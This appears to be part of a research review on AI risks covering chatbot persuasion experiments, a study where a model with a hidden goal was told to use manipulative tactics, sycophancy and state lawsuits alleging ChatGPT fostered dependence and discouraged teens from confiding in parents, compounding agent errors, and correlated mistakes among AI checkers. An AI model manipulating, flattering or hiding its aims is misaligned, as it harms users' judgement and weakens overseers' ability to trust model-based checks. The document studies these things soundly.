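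The 2026 contest between AI and expert humans is the most demanding test so far. Participants discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues they thought they could argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

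| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage held on all ten issues, and no individual human clearly beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

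The AI won mainly because it wrote faster. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where it would have to talk at a human pace. The debaters were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a doctor may be persuasive in ways that a debating champion is not.

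When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In earlier studies, roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect remained after about a month, so most of it seems to disappear within weeks and most of the rest within a year. A conversation in the last week of an election campaign could therefore have several times the effect of one several months earlier.

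### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns often need people to act, and opinion surveys are a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

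The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. Supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for collecting signatures, which it increased by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, was the best for signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points. The two effects may differ because opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

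AI companies that test only whether a model changes opinions could miss its ability to mobilise supporters. In politics, that ability may matter more than changing opinions, because it is usually easier to get a sympathiser to act than to convert an opponent.

In one test in the contest with expert humans, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are low-stakes decisions, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get similar results when the stakes are high.

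### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Most of these experiments measured persuasion of any kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focused on manipulation. The researchers define it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, so they measured how often the model tried it separately from how often people changed their minds.

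The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, talked with the model, divided the money again, and then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice. One group's model had a hidden goal, such as steering participants to the risky fund, and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group's model had the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking with a model.

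With the instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% without them. But the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy, and both did better than the cards. The instructions sometimes helped in the other subjects. The manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about health supplements.

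Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

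The experiments do not show that manipulation is harmless or useless. Both versions of the model concealed their purpose, so the experiments compared more manipulation with less and did not include a fully honest chatbot. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not try to cause serious harm. They also did not study companionship or romance, where a chatbot would have much more information about a person's weaknesses and months to use it. The results varied so much by subject and country that Akbulut and colleagues advise companies to test a model in each setting where people will use it.

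In tests so far, chatbots have persuaded people about as well by making many plausible claims as by applying emotional pressure. This makes harmful persuasion harder to detect, because a filter that looks for threats and guilt-tripping would miss a polite conversation full of invented statistics.

### What happens when people can walk away?

A person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and almost all of these experiments measure only acceptance. The participants were members of survey websites who had agreed to take part for money. In the *Science* study, they could leave after two exchanges and still receive full payment, yet conversations lasted seven exchanges on average. But people who sign up for paid surveys may be more willing than others to discuss politics with a machine.

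In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried to find out what it would cost to get people to start such a conversation. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and later offered $1 to those who did. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a video had each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 5 percentage points after five weeks, so they used that figure to work out the cost of each person persuaded:

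| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by ads and paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends on the column of assumed effects. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect outside a survey and that the video would keep 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the cost of persuading someone with ads would fall to about $7. If the chatbot also lost half its effect, its cost would rise to between $96 and $147. The figures therefore can't establish which method is cheaper. They also concern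 support for one policy, and changing a vote probably costs more.

The recruitment figures are more informative because they come from real behaviour. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A campaign that reached all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would win over about 5,500 people. The newer models that beat campaign ads still can't persuade people who never start talking to them.

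Campaigns and covert influence operations have to find an audience for their chatbots, just as they do for fake articles. The companies that run popular chatbots already have one. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics. If such a company, or someone who gained control of its model, wanted to favour one side, it would need to spend almost nothing on recruiting people. Users who came for help with a recipe would not sit through 14 minutes of political argument, but they might not notice a slight slant in the answers to their own questions. In one experiment described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a chatbot inserted sponsored content into its replies, and 13% more participants reported being influenced than in a version without ads.

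### Influence that nobody ordered

In all of these cases, somebody decided what the chatbot should promote. A chatbot can also influence people without being given such a goal. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. On the study's rating scale, those who talked with a flattering version were about 1.1 points more convinced that they were in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI.

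The problem is hard to fix because users like the flattery and so won't complain about it. A company that trains its model on users' ratings, or judges it by how often they come back, will tend to reward flattery without meaning to. The person on the other side of the conflict bears some of the harm but doesn't get to rate the model.

The experiment measured people's intentions after a conversation and did not follow their relationships. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that the greater danger comes from repetition. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider others.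 A safety test that checks replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. The researchers present this as something that could happen. They also note that long use can help people, and that studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness.

Some American states say serious harm has already happened. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, the eight states allege that the company built ChatGPT in a way that makes users emotionally dependent on it and confirms their delusions, and that it misled people about the dangers. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves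 or others. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they had told it.

No court has established these allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All the incidents may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The states reply that the current version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

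The flattery experiment makes part of the states' case more plausible, because it shows that an agreeable chatbot can make people surer of themselves and keener to return. These effects are much less severe than a delusion or a suicide. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in individual cases. Li and colleagues observe that someone who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, using it because they are isolated, or both. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning volunteers a more or a less agreeable chatbot for several months, but they could not ethically do this with the vulnerable people the lawsuits describe.

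## Do errors multiply when models are chained together?

In a chain, each model or step uses the previous one's output as its input, as in AutoGPT. The chances of success at each step multiply, so a small failure rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Real agents roughly follow this pattern, but they do better than it predicts when they can repair their mistakes. Using several agents on one task can greatly improve or seriously worsen the results, depending on the task. An often-quoted figure for such teams, a 17-fold amplification of errors, does not measure failed tasks.

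### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all of them is pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Long chains are very sensitive to small changes in p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a single step, but a 100-step task would go from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times in ten.

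A chain of twenty steps, each with an independent 5% chance of failure, fails 64% of the time. That is less than 100%, the sum of the individual chances, because a run with several errors still counts as one failure. Chaining therefore makes failure common without multiplying the errors. The risks would compound, in the sense of exceeding the sum of their parts, only if one error made others more likely or more damaging.

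The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that nobody corrects errors, none of which is quite true of real work.

Failures tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. If half of an agent's tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and the other half are harder, with a 90% success rate per step, the average success rate per step is still 95%. But over 20 steps, the agent completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall, instead of the 36% it would complete if every step had a 95% chance of success.

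If the failure rate changes during a task, the chance of success can be higher or lower than it would be at a constant rate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If its success rate drops to 97% for the last 50 steps, perhaps because it is losing track of the task, that chance falls to 13%.

Recovering from errors can change the result even more. An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of them has an effective failure rate of 1%, so it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. A separate checker can have the same effect if it catches the errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a travel-planning test in which each plan had to meet many requirements. GPT-4 often met individual requirements but produced a fully acceptable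 plan only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that combined such models with outside programs to verify the plans reached about 65%.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The most influential data on long tasks come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR. The researchers measured how long people took to do 170 tasks, mostly in programming and related fields, and how often AI agents succeeded at each. An agent's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks at which the agent has a 50% success rate.

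Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The model is a version of pⁿ that doesn't depend on what counts as a step, since completing one 60-minute task and completing six 10-minute tasks have the same chance of success.

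The half-life model implies that an agent can be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks about a third as long as the half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, 99% on tasks a seventieth as long, and 99.9% on tasks a seven-hundredth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the 2025 data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The model therefore predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, but it reached that rate only on tasks of 15 minutes.

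The gap between 15 and 19 minutes was small enough to be noise, but METR found that agents' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at going back to correct failed parts of a task. He also pointed out that the human results combined people of different abilities, which can produce the same pattern.

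In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about AI agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that let the failure rate rise or fall over the course of a task and found that it fell for every model. The analysis used a parameter, k, that equals 1 when the rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls. The value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

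The revision raises the predicted success rate on long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can do very reliably. For an agent with a ten-hour half-life, the predicted chance of success on a 20-hour task is 25% with a constant failure rate and 35% with k = 0.6. But the longest task it can do with 99% reliability falls from nearly nine minutes to about 30 seconds. Ord warned that such figures are very uncertain, because another curve that fits the data equally well puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher than his preferred curve does.

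However, the falling rate may not be real. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that results of this kind cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. When failures cluster because some tasks are harder than others, as described above, the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a half-life would predict, even if the failure rate within each task never changes. Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of varying difficulty, fitted the usual curve, and got a k of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

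Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, both attempts will succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both will succeed half the time. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two attempts should both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a task twice as long.

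Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the failure rate appeared to rise during a task. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed the same pattern at first, but none did when Zhao separated tasks that people had been timed on from tasks whose length was estimated. Even a real rise could mean either that mistakes build up or that longer tasks are harder for AI per minute of human work. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out which.

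*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its 10,664 agent runs include kinds of task that can be made longer without otherwise changing much. In 28 of 36 model-task combinations, the pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. The curve fits are fairly good evidence that pⁿ is a sensible first guess, though the comparison did not include curves with a slowly changing failure rate. In the other eight combinations, success followed a threshold pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect until the task reached a critical length. A company that tested such an agent only on short tasks would get no warning of the drop.

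### What happens after a mistake

The half-life model barely covers what an agent does after it makes a mistake. METR's researchers read records of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

Other evidence suggests that agents perform worse over long runs. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of web-browsing agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks within a longer history of interactions, success fell below 10%, even though the agents still had access to the information they needed. They mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. In another study, programming agents in long conversations reread files and repeated commands that had already failed.

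An agent's performance may decline over time partly because of its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect called self-conditioning, in which language models become more likely to make errors after seeing their own earlier errors. A plausible reason is that a model continues the text it is given, and text that contains mistakes is more likely to continue with mistakes.

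Self-conditioning does not change pⁿ, which is the chance of finishing with no errors and so doesn't depend on what happens after the first one. It matters for work that can survive a few errors, such as a long report that somebody will edit. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it will make about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%.

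### When several agents share the work

A developer can also divide a task among several agents. The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from Google and MIT. Its 2026 version covers 260 configurations, built from nine language models, six sets of test tasks and five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
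- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** one agent divides up the work, directs the others and checks what they produce.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they reach an answer.
- **Hybrid:** one agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves.

The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team of three had to share what a single agent could spend alone. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent, so a fall of 70% in game planning means that the success rate dropped from 56.8% to 17.0%:

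| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
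| Game planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but this is nearly useless as a guide because it averages large gains and large losses.

The gains came on tasks that divide naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at how a merger would affect operations. The game-planning task was to make objects in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent its budget on messages, though the job needed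 very few. These losses come from dividing the work badly, and pⁿ doesn't describe them.

Kim and colleagues are most confident that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 94% of the combinations of model and task they checked in software and command-line work, but two other results weaken it. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical term that most directly tests the rule was also no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105).

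Their method for predicting the best arrangement chose correctly for 87% of the configurations they had held back. For three newer models doing web research, it picked the hybrid team every time, but a centralised or decentralised team did better in each case.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, decentralised teams 7.8-fold, hybrid teams 5.1-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These "trace-level" estimates are based on the amount of text in records of the agents' work, and measure how much extra work coordination failures cause compared with a single agent.

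The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. Any larger multiplier must measure something other than the increase in failed tasks. Kim and colleagues put that increase at about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average success rates they report imply even less. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and the other three arrangements failed 0.98 to 1.03 times as often as the single agent.

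Independent agents never see one another's work, so a mistake can't spread from one to the next. It can still end up in the combined answer, because nothing compares the agents' outputs. The misreading is easy to make because the study's introduction describes individual mistakes that cascade to the final output.

When the researchers tested which features of a team predicted its success, error amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658). It appeared to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but that result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many features at once. This is only weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because the study assigns each arrangement one amplification figure and uses it for every model and task. The analysis therefore relies on just five values, and their effect is hard to separate from that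 of other differences between the arrangements.

The rate of factual errors is a more direct measure. It was 4.6% higher in independent teams than for a single agent, and 22.7% lower on average in teams whose agents checked or challenged one another's work. The one clear case of mistakes spreading between agents was a modest increase in rounding and unit errors, far smaller than 17-fold. These errors affected 26.4% of the hybrid teams' work, compared with 21–24% for a single agent, because agents passed on slightly wrong numbers for others to calculate with.

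### Why teams fail

Success rates don't show what went wrong inside a team. Mert Cemri and colleagues tried to find out in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which human annotators labelled records of agents' runs. They identified 14 kinds of failure. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Albayaydh and colleagues describe the three families into which the 14 fall:

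- **Specification:** the instructions or roles that people gave the agents were unclear or badly designed.
- **Misalignment between agents:** the agents misunderstood one another, withheld information or worked at cross purposes.
- **Verification:** nobody checked the result properly, or the check missed the error.

Only some of these failures resemble a mistake that passes from step to step. An unclear instruction can mislead every agent at once, so their failures are not independent, and making each agent more accurate may not help much. A team can also fail when every agent does its own part correctly, if two of them interpret the task differently. Albayaydh and colleagues note that researchers studying groups of software agents identified coordination as a central problem long before language models. But agents now receive their roles and send their messages in ordinary language, which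 leaves more room for misunderstanding than a formal protocol.

### When larger groups do better

Adding more agents can help substantially under the right conditions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which agents work through a shared store instead of giving one another orders or exchanging messages directly. Each agent publishes its findings in the store, citing any earlier findings it used. The others can search the store, but a search returns only a few results, and findings that other agents have cited rank higher.

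Going from one agent to 16 raised a small open model's success rate from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 24% to 56% on a set of mathematical proofs. In a search for contradictions planted in software manuals, a single agent found 4.1% of them, a group of 16 found 29.4%, and a group of 128 found 50.9%. On software repairs, the gains stopped at eight agents.

Kim and colleagues used the same web research test, and the difference in results is partly due to computing budgets. They held the total budget fixed, whereas each agent that joins ScaleMAS adds its own. But a bigger budget doesn't explain everything, because debating teams in the same experiments used almost nine times as much computation with 16 agents as with two and stayed at around 30%. In a debate, every agent has to read what all the others write, so the reading grows with the group, while an agent in ScaleMAS reads the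 same amount in each search however many agents there are.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit came from sharing. On web research, four agents scored 55.1% with a common store, 46.8% when each could read only its own notes, and 38.0% with no store. About half of the improvement therefore came from reading one another's work, and the rest from keeping searchable notes.

Whether errors multiply also depends on the task. A chain needs every step to succeed, but a search may need only one agent to find the answer. If each of 16 agents has an independent 10% chance of finding a crucial document, the chance that at least one does is 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Agents too unreliable for a chain can therefore still work in a search, provided the group can recognise the right answer when one of them finds it. The same applies to hacking, where an attacker may need only one way in.

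ScaleMAS also coped well with a broken agent. Seven working agents and one that failed at every step scored 19.4% on the search for contradictions, the same as the seven alone. However, the broken agent published nothing, so the test shows only that a group can manage without one of its agents. An agent that publishes a convincing falsehood would be a harder test. Citations offer some protection, since findings that named genuine evidence received about twice as many citations as those that named other documents. But these citations come from the other agents, so they protect the group only if those agents can distinguish a sound finding from a plausible mistake.

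## Can unreliable models catch one another's mistakes?

In the Google and MIT study of agent teams, agents made factual errors less often when they checked one another's work. So a checker, which is anything that judges a model's output before anyone uses it, can help without being perfect. But a second model adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first, and several studies have found that the best models share many of their mistakes. Software that tests an answer exactly doesn't have this weakness, but it works only for some tasks.

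### What a second check is worth

Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks and gets 10% wrong, and a checker misses 20% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 20 get through, or 2% of all tasks. If a second checker also misses 20% of errors, independently of the first, only 4 get through, or 0.4%.

But the second checker gets only the errors that the first one missed, and these may be unusually hard to spot. If it misses 80% of them, 16 get through, or 1.6%. Someone who tested the two checkers separately might not notice this, because each could miss exactly 20 of the 100 errors even when 16 of those are the same ones.

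Checkers also reject correct work. If the first checker rejects 10% of the 900 correct pieces, it raises 90 false alarms and catches 80 errors, so 53% of its rejections are wrong. That share rises as the worker improves. If the worker's error rate were 1%, the same checker would catch 8 errors and reject 99 correct pieces, so 93% of its rejections would be wrong. A person reviewing its rejections might soon stop taking them seriously.

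A second checker with the same 10% false alarm rate would reject another 81 correct pieces. That may be worthwhile if it catches 16 of the remaining 20 errors, but not if it catches only 4.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In "N-version programming", several people or teams separately write a program for the same job. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing slats and flaps on its A310.

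The classic test of whether such programs fail independently is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

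Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

The students had struggled with the same parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not made their thinking independent.

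Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single problem and might not apply to others. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and the two researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work.

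Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Different combinations of agent, model and programming language produced 48 programs that passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was again geometrical. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

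Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so a large part of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting protects well against one bad program, but it gives no protection when two of the three have the same fault.

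### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Measuring this is harder than it sounds, because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency therefore takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

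*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) improved on this measure. Its version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since mistakes were only slightly more similar on hard questions. The tests were all multiple choice, and the researchers did not establish why the mistakes converge.

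In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

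Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because many multiple-choice questions include one especially plausible wrong answer. This may explain the overlap, but it is still a problem when one model checks another, since the checker may choose the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key are a better reason to be cautious about the measured overlap. The best models would all be marked wrong for answering such a question correctly, which would make their errors look more alike than they are.

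Voting among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting could not reveal which one. Part of the shortfall arose because weaker models could outvote the best one.

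Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concluded that the three models are nearly a single source, and contrasted their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters.

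However, the method makes a high correlation likely. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters always say about 50%, both will be off by about −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they share no bias. This affects all imperfect forecasters to some degree, so 0.77 probably overstates how much the three models have in common.

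The study has other limits. Its models are old by current standards. They may also have seen some of the outcomes in training, because they answered in 2025 and some questions had been settled as early as 2019. Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this looked likely, and the correlation barely changed (0.78).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. The researchers asked models to judge which of two responses was better, in cases that already had a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

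Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three leading models, with an average correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges at that level of correlation can never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8.

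| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was about one percentage point more accurate than an average member. If the three had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The last row shows that diversity is not enough. The mixed group had the most independent information but did worse than the three best models, because its small models were wrong so often. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions, about safety, where the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy.

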